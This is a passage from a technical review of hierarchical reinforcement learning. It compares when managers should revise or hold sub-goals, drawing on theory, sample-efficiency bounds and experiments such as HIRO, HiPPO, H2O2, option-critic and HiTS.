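Q(s, g) ← r + γ max Q(s′, g′)

The agent can still run each sub-goal to its end while it collects this experience. In the grid, the second update gives the manager credit for being able to head straight for the goal after a jump, even if the agent actually went back down. Liu and Jing's experiments with random movement generally favoured combining this update with running each sub-goal to its end.

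### Hierarchies with more than two levels

With two levels, the manager can always choose the current sub-goal again, so its best new choice is at least as good as continuing. This may not be true with three levels, because the top manager cannot directly choose the sub-goal that the middle manager has currently set.

Suppose a building manager tells a floor manager to get a robot carrying a parcel to the lift, and the floor manager sends the worker along the north corridor. The floor manager considers only the number of steps, while the building manager also loses reward if the parcel gets wet. Halfway along the corridor, the robot passes the kitchen, which is now the shortest way to the lift but has a wet floor. If everyone keeps to the current sub-goals, the robot stays in the corridor. If the building manager chooses again, it can only repeat "go to the lift", and the floor manager then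 picks the kitchen. For the building manager, continuing might be worth −10 and its best new choice −14.

Liu and Jing give an abstract counterexample of this kind. Every manager in it makes the best choice for its own task, but when the managers choose again from the top, the agent takes an action that is worse for the top manager's task than the one it would otherwise have taken.

Their theorem excludes such cases with a compatibility condition, which requires that either the hierarchy has only two levels or the top manager can directly choose everything that any lower level can choose, including, taken literally, single actions. The 21 managers in Dayan and Hinton's 8 by 8 maze do not meet this condition, because the top manager can send the agent to another quarter of the maze but cannot order a single step.

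A deeper hierarchy can still revise its sub-goals safely if it compares values first. Another of Liu and Jing's theorems shows that changing whether a level regains control in a given state does no harm if the new arrangement is worth at least as much as the old one to the task in question in that state. The building manager would compare −10 with −14 and leave the floor manager alone. But this comparison requires the value of the building manager's own task for every sub-goal that might be active at lower levels, and most feudal systems do not learn these values.

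### Errors, learning workers and the cost of switching

All these results use exact values, but a trained network has only estimates. Suppose continuing is worth −20 and switching −22, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2. At any one check, switching has a 24% chance of looking better. If the errors were also independent from one check to the next, the agent would switch wrongly at least once in ten checks about 94% of the time. A network tends to make similar errors in neighbouring states, so the chance of a wrong switch would probably be lower, but the agent could also repeat the same mistake for longer.

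Requiring a margin before switching solves part of the problem. If every estimate is within e of the true value and the agent switches only when the estimated gain is more than 2e, the true gain is positive whenever it switches. The interruption theorem still applies because the agent is free not to switch in doubtful cases. The agent will miss some small improvements, and it is hard to know how large e should be for a neural network, particularly in states the agent has rarely visited.

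Interruption can work well even with rough value estimates. In preliminary tests of the mission task, interruption based on a crudely learned estimate did almost as well as interruption based on the exact solution. Arriving at a cloudy site earns nothing, so the difference between a good and a bad choice was often large.

As the worker learns, the manager's value estimates go out of date, which is the problem HIRO's relabelling addresses. The manager might then abandon a sub-goal that the worker has since learned to reach.

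Frequent interruption also affects what the worker can learn. If the manager replaces a sub-goal after three steps, the worker's next actions serve a different sub-goal, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether the worker would have reached the first one. Liu and Jing therefore recommend letting each sub-goal run to its end while collecting experience, even if the finished agent will choose a sub-goal at every step. Their proofs compare ideal managers directing fixed workers, and do not guarantee what a whole hierarchy will learn in a limited time.

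The interruption theorem assumes that an option stops affecting actions as soon as it ends. This is another reason it doesn't cover FeUdal Networks, in which an abandoned goal continues to affect the worker's actions for several steps.

These proofs also assume no penalty for switching itself. The values already account for the physical effort of turning around. In the example with the moving mass, speed is part of the state, so an option that would have to brake hard has a lower value. The values usually don't include computation and communication. If each switch carries a penalty κ, the agent should switch only when V(s) − Q(s, o) is greater than κ, and the same proof holds. Some systems include such a penalty in training, as a later section explains.

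### When the manager cannot see the whole state

The comparison between Q(s, o) and V(s) also assumes that the manager observes the full state. If it observes only that the robot is in the east corridor, it has a single value for trying the door, averaged over days when the door is locked and days when it is open. The theorem would hold again if the manager treated everything it had observed as its state, but it gives no guarantee for a manager that reacts only to the current observation.

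Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, study how an agent should learn in this situation. Their agent has a single level, with no manager or worker, and several states can look the same to it. Their algorithm, Committed Q-learning, differs from ordinary Q-learning in only one respect. The agent chooses an action when its observation changes and repeats that action until the observation changes again. (Instead of a single action, it can also commit to a fixed random mixture of actions.)

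An example with a corridor shows why this helps. The agent starts next to a corridor of k cells that all look alike. It can go left, which loses 1 point and ends the episode, or go right into the corridor. It loses 1 point for each corridor cell it enters and gains k points for reaching the exit at the far end. Going right all the way therefore earns a total of 0, which is better than −1.

Let v be the agent's estimate of what the corridor is worth if it always goes right, and p the share of its right moves that it makes from the last cell. Every other right move costs 1 point and leaves the agent in the corridor, so

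v = (1 − p)(v − 1) + pk, which gives v = k + 1 − 1/p

If the agent commits to going right, it makes one right move from each cell, so p = 1/k and v = 1, which is the true value of the first cell in the corridor. With this value, the agent correctly chooses to go in.

If the agent instead moves left or right with equal probability at every step, it spends most of its time near the entrance. In a corridor of ten cells, only one in 55 of its moves to the right starts from the last cell. The same formula gives v = 11 − 55 = −44. Leaving at once now looks much better, but only because the agent's wandering has distorted the estimate. In an experiment with 1,000 runs, Eberhard and colleagues found that Committed Q-learning quickly learned the best policy, while ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

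The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, in which each state always produces the same observation and every policy eventually ends the episode. If the agent keeps trying every choice and its learning rate shrinks on a particular schedule, the Q table converges with probability 1. If the environment is also "rewire-robust", the resulting policy is the best of all policies that use only the current observation.

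An environment is rewire-robust if every policy that is best after rewiring is also best in the original. Rewiring takes a group of states that look alike and changes which entrance leads to which of the group's entry states, or mixes the entrances at random, while everything inside the group stays the same. A corridor with a second entrance near the far end is rewire-robust, because going right is best wherever the agent comes in. Earlier proofs required states that look alike to have the same values under the best policy, which isn't true even in a simple corridor.

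The condition can fail when a group is worth entering from one side but not from the other. A single value for the group would then have to be high for one side and low for the other. Dayan and Hinton's example of a quarter divided by a barrier is similar.

Their managers also used the same timing as Committed Q-learning, since each one chose again only when the agent entered a new region at its own level. The 2026 theorem gives that rule some support but does not prove that their system converges, because the effect of a command in a feudal hierarchy changes as the lower levels learn, whereas an action in Committed Q-learning always has the same effect in a given state.

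The theorem does not conflict with the case for interruption either, because it concerns how to choose while learning. Once the agent has learned one fixed choice for each observation, choosing at every step produces the same behaviour as committing until the observation changes. Eberhard and colleagues prove that commitment is sufficient for learning such a policy under their conditions. They do not prove that it is necessary, or that an agent with a memory should commit in this way.

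An agent with memory can solve some problems that a purely reactive agent cannot. In a classic test called the T-maze, a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. An agent that reacts only to what it sees at the junction cannot know which way to go. If it also remembers the first observation, the problem becomes rewire-robust and Committed Q-learning can solve it. Elapsed time can also help. A robot that has been at the east door for 20 steps has good reason to think the door is locked, even if the camera image has not changed.

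### How much data a hierarchy can save

If choosing at every step is best for a trained agent, long-lasting sub-goals need some other justification. One is that they can reduce the experience an agent needs in order to learn. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses a result by Fruit and Lazaric from 2017 that separates this benefit from its price. Regret is the reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. For an agent that learns to choose among fixed options and runs each to its end,

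total regret = regret from learning which options to choose + T × (best value without options − best value with options)

where T is the number of steps and the values are averages per step. The first term is usually smaller than for a flat agent because there are fewer choices to learn. The second term never stops growing, however. If the options cost the agent 0.01 points per step, it loses 10,000 points over a million steps however well it learns to choose among them.

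Interruption reduces the second loss without any new learning, as it did in the landmark example.

Giving a learner the right hierarchy can greatly reduce its regret. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy has an expected regret that grows at least in proportion to 2^(W/2), where W is the length of one stretch of the task. For W = 20, this factor is 1,024. A learner with the hierarchy needs to plan only at the start and at the step after that stretch, and avoids the exponential growth. The paper also describes tasks that seem to suit their hierarchy but still make the learner lose an amount proportional to the length of the episode.

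For a manager that sets sub-goals, *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the amount of data needed as proportional to

|S||G||Ω| / ((1 − γⁿ)³ε²)

Here |S|, |G| and |Ω| are the numbers of states, final goals and options, n is the number of steps an option lasts, and ε is the acceptable error. With γ = 0.99, raising n from 1 to 10 makes this about 870 times smaller if the number of options stays the same. The total saving is less because the worker also needs its own training data.

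At n = 1, the hierarchy needs about as much data as a flat agent. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a bound from Robert and colleagues (2023). In these formulas, however, n describes the choices the manager learns from. An agent can learn the values of ten-step options and then use them to choose at every step, as the landmark agent did. It still learns faster, although Liu and Jing's grid shows that an agent using values learned this way may miss the best route.

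A large set of options can also cancel out the saving. If there are four possible actions and the manager needs a separate option for every ten-action sequence, it has 4¹⁰ options, or about a million. By the same formula, the manager alone would need roughly 300 times as much data as a flat agent. Liu and Jing raise a similar objection to a result by Wen and colleagues (2020), which guarantees that planning with a hierarchy finds the best policy. The guarantee is impractical because the number of sub-tasks it requires grows exponentially.

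Most of these results assume that the options or the hierarchy already exist. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that learns both levels in parallel. The amount of data this algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the lower level's behaviour meets two conditions. When the agent has to reach a goal and rewards are rare, the paper's upper limit on the data needed is strictly lower than the limit for the equivalent flat algorithm. Both limits are for the worst case, so the flat algorithm may still learn faster on a particular task.

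## Experiments on how long a sub-goal should be held

The interruption theorem applies to a trained manager with correct values and a worker that no longer changes. For a hierarchy that is still learning, the best evidence comes from experiments that vary the holding period on the same task. These can be hard to interpret because a longer period usually means both that the manager learns from records covering more steps and that the agent behaves differently while collecting them. Setting c = 1 in FeUdal Networks, for example, changed both the records and the behavior.

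### Separate periods for learning and behaviour

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the two separately. They used HIRO on four tasks with the simulated ant: Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Block and Ant Block Maze. In the last two, the robot has to push a small block to a target. Each sub-goal was a change in the robot's position.

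Each of the manager's records covers c_train steps, and the manager holds each sub-goal for c_expl steps while the agent collects experience. Both values are normally 10. With c_train = 10 and c_expl = 1, the manager chooses a new sub-goal at every step, but each record credits a single sub-goal with the reward from ten steps. Each setting had five runs of 10 million steps.

The manager did well on Ant Maze and Ant Push only when c_train was greater than 1. Beyond that, longer records had no clear advantage on any task. Larger values of c_expl tended to improve success on Ant Push, Ant Block and Ant Block Maze, but made no difference on Ant Maze.

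Even with c_expl = 1, the hierarchy often made some progress, while a flat agent made almost none. Holding sub-goals for several steps therefore cannot fully explain the hierarchy's success. A manager that tries random target positions may explore better than a flat agent that tries random forces at the joints, even if the target changes at every step.

The experiment may understate one benefit of holding a sub-goal. Jameson argued in 1990 that a constant sub-goal makes the worker's future reward easier to predict. Nachum and colleagues trained the worker as if the current sub-goal would never change, so that c_expl would not affect its training targets. The worker's predictions therefore assumed a constant sub-goal at every setting of c_expl, and a longer period could not make that reward easier to predict.

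### A flat agent trained on the hierarchy's experience

If a hierarchy succeeds because it finds better experience, a flat agent should be able to learn from that experience. Nachum and colleagues tested this with a "shadow" agent, a flat agent trained alongside the hierarchy. Its training data was 70% its own experience and 30% the hierarchy's.

The shadow agent did about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. It did best when it learned from three steps of reward at a time, using the target

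r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + γQ(s₃, a₃)

where s₃ is the state after three steps and a₃ is the action the current policy would choose there. This gives a flat agent much of the benefit of a longer c_train, because a reward affects the estimates for earlier states sooner. But multi-step rewards were not enough by themselves. A flat agent that used them without the hierarchy's data still made almost no progress.

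The hierarchy therefore needed some way to find good experience, but it needed its sub-goals little, if at all, to learn a good policy from that experience.

### Flat agents that hold a way of exploring

Nachum and colleagues then tried to get the same exploration without a manager. Explore & Exploit trains two flat policies, one to maximise the task's reward and the other to reach random positions. Every c_switch steps, the agent picks the first policy with probability 0.8 or the second with probability 0.2. A second method, Switching Ensemble, trains five policies on the task's reward and picks one at random every c_switch steps.

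Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except Ant Block Maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except Ant Push. Both methods almost always did better with c_switch above 1.

In Explore & Exploit, the agent spends a fifth of its time exploring whatever the value of c_switch, but a larger c_switch makes it explore for longer at a stretch. After each exploring period of c_switch steps, it has a 20% chance of exploring again, so it explores for an average of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 periods in a row. That is 12.5 steps if c_switch = 10 but only 1.25 steps if c_switch = 1, which is too few for the ant to walk far.

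These results suggest that much of the value of holding a sub-goal comes from exploration. If so, a long holding period is most useful while the agent still has much to discover, and a trained manager has less reason to use one. This fits Liu and Jing's advice to let sub-goals run to their end during data collection.

Like a hierarchy, the flat methods kept separate networks for their separate policies. Combining these networks into one made performance worse, particularly for Explore & Exploit. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to these designs and tasks. They did not test, for example, whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks. However, in 2008 Jong, Hester and Stone had also identified exploration as a key benefit of options, in much simpler grid worlds.

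### Benefits other than exploration

*On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) describes experiments in which a hierarchy explored worse than a flat agent but still learned better. The experiments extended the table-based version of HAC and ran it 200 times at each setting in small mazes without random events. On a 20 by 20 grid, the flat agent took an average of 3,064 steps to reach the goal in its first episode. With one of the update methods, agents with two and three levels took 5,176 and 8,010.

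The hierarchy was slow at first because the lower levels quickly learned to reach sub-goals while the top manager was still choosing them at random, so as they improved, they took the agent to useless places more reliably. Over all of training, however, the hierarchical agents generally did better than the flat ones, even when a flat policy collected all the data and de Vries and colleagues adjusted the flat agent's updates to carry rewards equally far back.

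The advantage came from how the hierarchy learned. Suppose the agent goes from A to B in eight steps. With HAC's hindsight actions, the manager can treat B as the sub-goal it chose at A and update the value of A directly from B. It doesn't need to have set B as a sub-goal or held it for eight steps. The result therefore supports learning across many steps, but it isn't evidence for holding a sub-goal while collecting data. Flat agents that passed rewards back as far as possible were also competitive, especially in the smaller mazes.

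*Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) challenges the exploration account more directly. In their system, HiPPO, a manager chooses one of six skills every p steps, and both levels learn from the task's reward. HiPPO did poorly with p = 1. With a longer period, it did better than a flat agent that repeated each action for several steps, so Li and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not come only from sustained exploration in one direction.

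But repeating an action is a clumsy way to explore. A robot that applies the same forces to its joints for ten steps may fall over, while one that holds a skill for ten steps can adjust its movements at every step. Explore & Exploit has this flexibility because it holds a policy, so it better tests whether a flat agent can get the same benefit.

Li and colleagues also compared a fixed period of 10 steps with a random period between 5 and 15. After training, they changed the robot's mass, joint damping, inertia or friction and measured how its score changed without further training. The score fell less, or rose, with the random period in six of eight tests. When the ant's mass changed, for example, the score rose by 5% with the random period and fell by 14% with the fixed one.

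The evidence for greater robustness is modest. Each system had only five training runs, and the reported scores for damping and friction on one robot are identical for every agent, which may be a copying error. A flat agent's score also fell less than that of HiPPO with random periods in seven of the eight tests, although it was lower in all eight. Each physical change was present from the start of the test, so the manager did not have to respond to a change partway through.

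### Sub-goal distance when exploration is impossible

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance improved as the manager set sub-goals further ahead, levelled off at around 20 to 25 steps, and could fall if they were much further away. Exploration cannot explain these differences, because in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more.

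*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) found a similar middle range in a manipulation task with four runs per setting. Sub-goals that are too close leave the manager with a problem nearly as complex as the original task, while the worker has trouble reaching sub-goals that are too far away. A worker that can cover more ground between decisions can use more distant sub-goals.

That worker chose several actions in advance and carried them out without reacting to new observations. Performance improved as the number of actions rose from 1 to 5 but fell above 10, probably because small errors built up before the worker could correct them. A worker that reacts at every step does not have this problem, however long the manager holds the sub-goal.

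The best spacing seems to depend on the task too. The system in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) produces a chain of one, two or five sub-goals. Navigation performance depended more on the distance between sub-goals, while manipulation performance depended more on their number. A long chain of closely spaced sub-goals could restrict the worker too much when it needed precise control.

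These studies are good evidence that exploration is not the only reason to look several steps ahead. They are weaker evidence about how long to hold a sub-goal, since that can differ from how many steps away the sub-goal is. For example, a manager could set a target 25 steps away and reconsider it at every step.

### Longer time limits and less extended behaviour

A longer time limit on a sub-goal does not always lead to longer behaviour. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*, Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) trained a system called H2O2 on eight difficult tasks in which the agent has a first-person view and sees only part of its surroundings. The manager can either choose a single action or set a sub-goal, which ends when the worker appears to have reached it or when a time limit runs out.

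Avila Pires and colleagues tried time limits of 7, 16 and 32 steps, and measured the average number of steps per manager decision. If this average is r, the agent is continuing an earlier decision on a share 1 − 1/r of steps, so an average of 1.5 means it is doing so on a third of steps.

A limit of 16 led to about as much extended behaviour as a limit of 7, but lower reward. A limit of 32 led to the least extended behaviour and the lowest reward. At that setting, the manager spent about half of the first 2 billion frames setting sub-goals that the system rejected as impossible.

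The system rejects a sub-goal if the worker's own value estimate for it is too low, and the agent then stands still for one step. A bad sub-goal that passes this check can waste 32 steps instead of 7. Avila Pires and colleagues suspect that the manager's poor choices produced poor data for the worker, which then failed to learn useful behaviour. That left the manager with even less reason to set sub-goals. (Each rejected sub-goal lasts only one step, which presumably also lowered the average.)

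A second experiment lowered the manager's discount factor from 0.997 to 0.99 or 0.9 to encourage it to make decisions that last longer. The discount applies once per decision, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward 15 steps away keeps 0.9¹⁵ = 21% of its value if the manager chooses every action, but 0.9¹⁰ = 35% if each decision lasts an average of 1.5 steps. The manager's decisions did last longer, but it earned less reward, perhaps because it gave less weight to distant rewards and had fewer decisions to learn from.

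With the limit of 7, H2O2 was competitive with a strong flat agent, and sometimes slightly better. Flat agents that repeated each action for 8 or 12 frames did much worse than one that repeated it for 4, so H2O2's advantage did not come from repeating actions. But most of its decisions were single actions, and its sub-goals typically lasted only three to seven steps. The experiment gives a reason to keep time limits short while the worker is unreliable, but it cannot show which fixed period is best, because many sub-goals ended before the limit.

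### A simulated robot in four rooms

In a simulated robot study, the agent learned fastest when its options ended after almost every step. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained a wheeled robot to cross four connected rooms. They used option-critic, which trains four options on the task's reward and learns when to end each one. The place where an option ends serves as a sub-goal. A setting, φ, discourages the agent from ending an option.

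The table shows averages over five runs for some of the tested values. Training stopped at about 500,000 steps if the agent had not converged.

| φ | Average option length | Steps to converge | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.03 | 6.8 | 117,765 | 31.6 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |
| 0.10 | 33.4 | 500,336 | 41.8 |

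This result differs from the ant experiments, where longer periods helped exploration. A good route through the rooms takes only about 31 steps, so an option that lasts 45 steps can cover the whole task. The agent also explores partly by choosing random options, which it can do only when the current option ends, so it tries fewer of them when options rarely end. The best holding period therefore depends on the length of the task and on how the agent explores.

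In a separate experiment, however, Johnson and Weitzenfeld forced every option to end after one step, and the agent took 172,864 steps to converge, compared with 118,490 when it learned when to end them. The agent with φ = 0 converged in 91,826 steps even though its options also lasted about one step, so duration alone cannot explain both results.

Differences between experiments may explain some of this. The standard option-critic agent took 112,610, 118,490, 163,815 and 175,056 steps to converge in four experiments in the same rooms, apparently with the same settings. That range is wider than the gap between forced and learned endings. Chance is a less likely explanation for the much slower learning at high values of φ.

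With φ = 0, the agent often ended an option and then chose it again, so it could follow one behaviour for many steps while reconsidering it at nearly every step. The average option length does not distinguish this from constant switching.

An agent whose options could end only at hand-set sub-goals (the doorways and the goal) took about twice as long to converge as one that learned where to end its options, and its path was 11 steps longer. Johnson and Weitzenfeld think this was because the fixed sub-goals limited exploration, and not necessarily because doorways are worse places for sub-goals.

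### Sub-goals inside a reasoning network

*When to Re-Plan* studied the same question in a network that solves coloured-grid puzzles. The network repeatedly updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, before it gives an answer. Every P updates, a manager sets a direction for the hidden state to move in. An extra training term, the alignment loss, rewards the worker for moving the hidden state in that direction.

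The study measured performance as a loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the correct answer. Without sub-goals, the loss was 1.640. It was 1.674 at P = 1, 1.638 at P = 2 and 1.544 at P = 3, then stayed between 1.544 and 1.590 up to P = 8. The paper concludes that a sub-goal must last for several updates to be useful, and that holding it slightly too long does less harm than changing it too often.

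The headline loss of 1.544 came from a favourable run. Five runs at P = 3 had a mean loss of 1.595, with a standard deviation of 0.045 and a maximum of 1.662. The average improvement over the network without sub-goals was therefore 0.045 instead of 0.096, and at least one run had a higher loss than that network. The study repeated only the settings P = 3 and P = 4, so it is unknown how much the results for P = 1 or for no sub-goals would vary.

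If single runs at those settings vary as much as at P = 3, the standard error for comparing one of them with the five-run mean is about 0.045 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.049. The mean at P = 3 is 0.9 standard errors better than the result without sub-goals and 1.6 better than the result at P = 1. Chance could explain either difference. The differences between P = 3 and P = 8 are even less informative.

Another problem is that the influence of the alignment loss changes with P. The network adds up one alignment loss per sub-goal and multiplies the total by 0.05. Over 12 updates, there are 12 terms at P = 1 but only 3 at P = 4, so the alignment loss has up to four times as much influence at P = 1. Matching that influence at P = 4 would require a weight of about 0.20.

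In a separate experiment at P = 4, an alignment loss weight of 0.10 removed nearly all the benefit of sub-goals, and weights of 0.20 or more made the network perform worse than one without sub-goals. The poor result at P = 1 may therefore come from too much alignment loss rather than too little commitment. Dividing the total alignment loss by the number of sub-goals would have kept its weight about equal across values of P.

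All the losses in the main comparison also come from training puzzles, so they do not show whether the network became better at solving new ones. On a separate set of puzzles, the loss was 2.308 with sub-goals and 2.316 without, a difference of about 0.3%.

The study is only an analogy for an agent that acts in the world, because the worker's "environment" is the network's own hidden state and the puzzle does not change while the network works on it. An old sub-goal may stop being useful as the hidden state changes, but the worker cannot meet an unexpected external obstacle, such as a locked door.

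### What a fixed period leaves out

In an experiment with fixed periods, the length of the period determines both how often the manager chooses a sub-goal and how long it waits to choose again after something goes wrong. An event-triggered manager can respond quickly without choosing often. Suppose the delivery robot travels 500 steps and meets five unexpected obstacles at random times. The table compares three fixed periods with a manager that chooses whenever the robot detects an obstacle or 50 steps have passed since the last choice.

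| When the manager chooses | Most choices it can make | Average wait after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 500 | 0 steps |
| Every 10 steps | 50 | 4.5 steps |
| Every 34 steps | 15 | 16.5 steps |
| At an obstacle, or after 50 steps | 15 | 0 steps |

No fixed period can match the last row. If a period of 10 beats a period of 1, the reason may be that 500 choices are too many to learn from or leave too little time to explore, so the result does not show that waiting 4.5 steps at a locked door was useful. Random periods like HiPPO's have the same limitation, because their length does not depend on what the robot observes.

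The tasks in these experiments are also mostly predictable. In the ant tasks, the walls don't move, and the blocks move only when the robot pushes them. When nothing unexpected happens, waiting to choose a new sub-goal may do no harm. In Liu and Jing's grid, the manager trained to finish its sub-goals benefited from choosing at every step only when the random jump occurred. The best period on a predictable task may therefore be too long for a task where conditions change.

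Nachum and colleagues analyzed only fixed periods and left variable ones for future work. A fair comparison of the two would give a fixed-interval manager and an event-triggered manager the same average number of choices per episode, so that only the timing of those choices differed.

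## Experiments with random events, delays and moving objects

Revising sub-goals should help most when something unexpected happens. Liu and Jing tested this by adding random events to two kinds of task. They ran the same trained agents both with every sub-goal or option held to its end and with a new choice at every step.

### Slips and jumps in four rooms

In the first set of tests, the agent starts in a random cell of a grid with four connected rooms and has to reach a fixed goal. It learns with option-critic and has either four or eight options.

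Liu and Jing used two kinds of random event. In a local slip, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell. That cell may be the one it was heading for, so if slips have a probability of 1/3 and all four neighbours are free, the agent ends up in the wrong cell on a quarter of its moves. In teleportation, the agent lands in a random free cell anywhere on the grid. When it does not teleport, it can still slip.

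The experiments covered twelve settings, combining three probabilities for each kind of event (1/6, 1/3 and 1/2) with two numbers of options. Choosing at every step took fewer steps on average in all twelve. The table shows six of them, with the standard deviation across ten trained policies.

| Event | Options | Probability | Steps if each option runs to its end | Steps if the agent chooses every time | Steps saved |
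|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 8 | 1/6 | 17.5 ± 3.0 | 15.2 ± 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Slip | 8 | 1/3 | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 1/2 | 47.8 ± 12.2 | 38.1 ± 7.9 | 9.7 |
| Teleport | 4 | 1/6 | 88.8 ± 23.3 | 75.0 ± 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Teleport | 4 | 1/3 | 138.4 ± 34.6 | 110.2 ± 29.9 | 28.2 |
| Teleport | 4 | 1/2 | 168.4 ± 61.5 | 158.2 ± 60.3 | 10.2 |

The spread is wide because some policies were much better than others. It overstates the uncertainty about the saving, since each policy was run both ways and compared with itself. If the two ways of running were equally good, each would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of coming out ahead in all twelve settings.

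The saving grew steadily with randomness only with slips and eight options. With slips and four options it was 8.7, 7.0 and 9.3 steps. With teleportation it peaked at a probability of 1/3 for both numbers of options, possibly because an agent that teleports on half its moves has only about two moves before the next jump, so a better choice has little time to save steps.

The largest proportional saving, 28%, came with four options and the rarest slips, which suggests that part of the benefit is unrelated to random events. Switching early can also make up for options that end in awkward places, as it did in the 1999 landmark example. The experiment did not include a version of the grid without random events, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

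### Training for frequent choice

Liu and Jing's theory predicts a further gain if the manager also learns the values of choosing at every step. They trained a second group of agents this way but still ran each option to its end while collecting data. In tests where both groups chose at every step, the second group needed fewer steps in all twelve settings.

With teleportation, this extra saving grew with the probability of a jump. Agents with four options saved a further 18.6 steps at a probability of 1/6, 37.4 at 1/3 and 48.5 at 1/2. For agents with eight options, the figures were 23.4, 35.7 and 36.9. With slips, the extra saving rose and then fell. The policy loss (the performance lost by training the manager to finish its options) is probably greater when jumps are common and large. But the second group also used a different rule for learning when options should end, so the manager's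 values may not account for the whole difference.

A third group switched at every step from the start of training and did worse. In some of the slip settings, its learning curve was too high to fit on the plot. Liu and Jing attribute this to the poor training data that interrupted options produce. They therefore collect data with long options and use frequent choice only in the values the manager learns and in the finished agent.

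In a two-stage variant, the agent ran its options to their ends for 500 episodes, then froze them and retrained the manager with a new choice at every step. This variant did better than the original agents in all twelve settings, but worse than the single-stage method in ten. Once the manager's preferences change, it starts to use the frozen options in places where they have had little training.

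A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, gave weaker support for switching late in training. After 3 million steps, Liu and Jing copied each agent and trained both copies for another million. One copy used learned endings for its options, and the other chose an option again at every step. Choosing at every step raised the average return from 2,257 to 2,269 with two options and from 2,111 to 2,268 with eight. The standard deviations across 50 runs were between 500 and 700, so neither gain is certain.

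### An ant that jumps across the map

The clearest evidence that revision is more valuable when unexpected events occur comes from HAC, which trains its managers as if the worker were already perfect. Liu and Jing trained HAC agents in the usual way, then either kept each sub-goal to its end or let the manager choose again at every step. In one version of the ant task, they added random jumps after training, so that every ten steps the ant had a 10% chance of landing somewhere else on the map.

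| Task | Success if each sub-goal runs to its end | Success if the manager chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant with random jumps | 49.1% ± 5.9 | 72.1% ± 2.9 |
| Ant without jumps | 91.7% ± 1.4 | 94.0% ± 1.1 |
| Ant in four rooms | 69.1% ± 5.7 | 71.3% ± 6.0 |
| Robot arm | 73.1% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 4.1 |

Letting the manager choose sub-goals frequently raised success by two to three percentage points on the predictable tasks and by 23 on the task with jumps. The jumps lowered the ant's success by 43 points when it had to finish each sub-goal, but by only 22 when the manager could replace the sub-goal.

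In one recorded run, the ant jumped at step 10. With its old sub-goal, it barely moved until step 23, probably because the sub-goal was now too far away for the worker to pursue effectively. When the manager could choose a sub-goal at every step, it set a nearer one and the ant kept walking.

This test favours revision because the jump is large, it usually makes the old sub-goal useless, and the agent can observe its new position immediately. The delivery robot has a harder problem at the east door, because a locked door can look the same as an unlocked one. The experiment also compares only two extremes. A manager that chose again only after each jump might have done as well as one that chose at every step.

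Liu and Jing warn that other algorithms could perform worse if they switch to choosing goals frequently, especially if the manager has not finished learning. Their theorem on choosing a goal at every step assumes an optimal manager, and they suggest that a weaker manager should learn when to interrupt the current goal.

### Moving objects and timed sub-goals

The manager can predict the motion of some objects, such as a tennis ball in flight. The difficulty then is getting the racket to the right place at the right time.

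Moving objects cause trouble while the worker is still learning. Suppose a platform passes a ledge at step 12. Early in training, the worker needs 12 steps to walk to the ledge, so the manager learns that the robot can go there and step onto the platform. Later the worker gets there in 8 steps, and the platform has not arrived. HAC's hindsight actions cannot correct the record of the earlier walk, because they replace the intended position with the one the robot reached, but the platform's position at that moment depended on how long the walk took.

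*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) solves this with HiTS, a system in which the manager chooses both a target and an arrival time, such as "at the ledge in 12 steps". The worker sees the time left and gets a reward of 1 only if it is at the ledge when the time runs out, so it gains nothing by arriving early. The manager then chooses again, whether or not the worker succeeded.

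Gürtler and colleagues prove that, with hindsight actions, the manager's records no longer go out of date as the worker improves, provided the objects move independently of the agent. That condition fails when a racket hits a ball, but such contacts are brief, and the manager can learn to time its sub-goals around them. (HiTS also tests some sub-goals, as HAC does, and this brings back a little of the original problem.)

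HiTS was compared with HAC and a flat agent on three tasks that depend on timing. In Platforms, the agent has to start a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use the platform later. HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%, while the flat agent made no progress. Some HAC runs found a solution and then lost it as the worker became faster.

In Drawbridge, a ship has to wait before it unfurls its sails, because it cannot brake and loses all its momentum if it hits the closed bridge. HAC's worker reached every sub-goal quickly, so the manager ran out of ways to make it wait. In a tennis task with a simulated robot arm, HiTS returned about 40% of balls to the target area after 20 million steps. HAC learned to return a few balls, but its performance declined after about 1.5 million steps.

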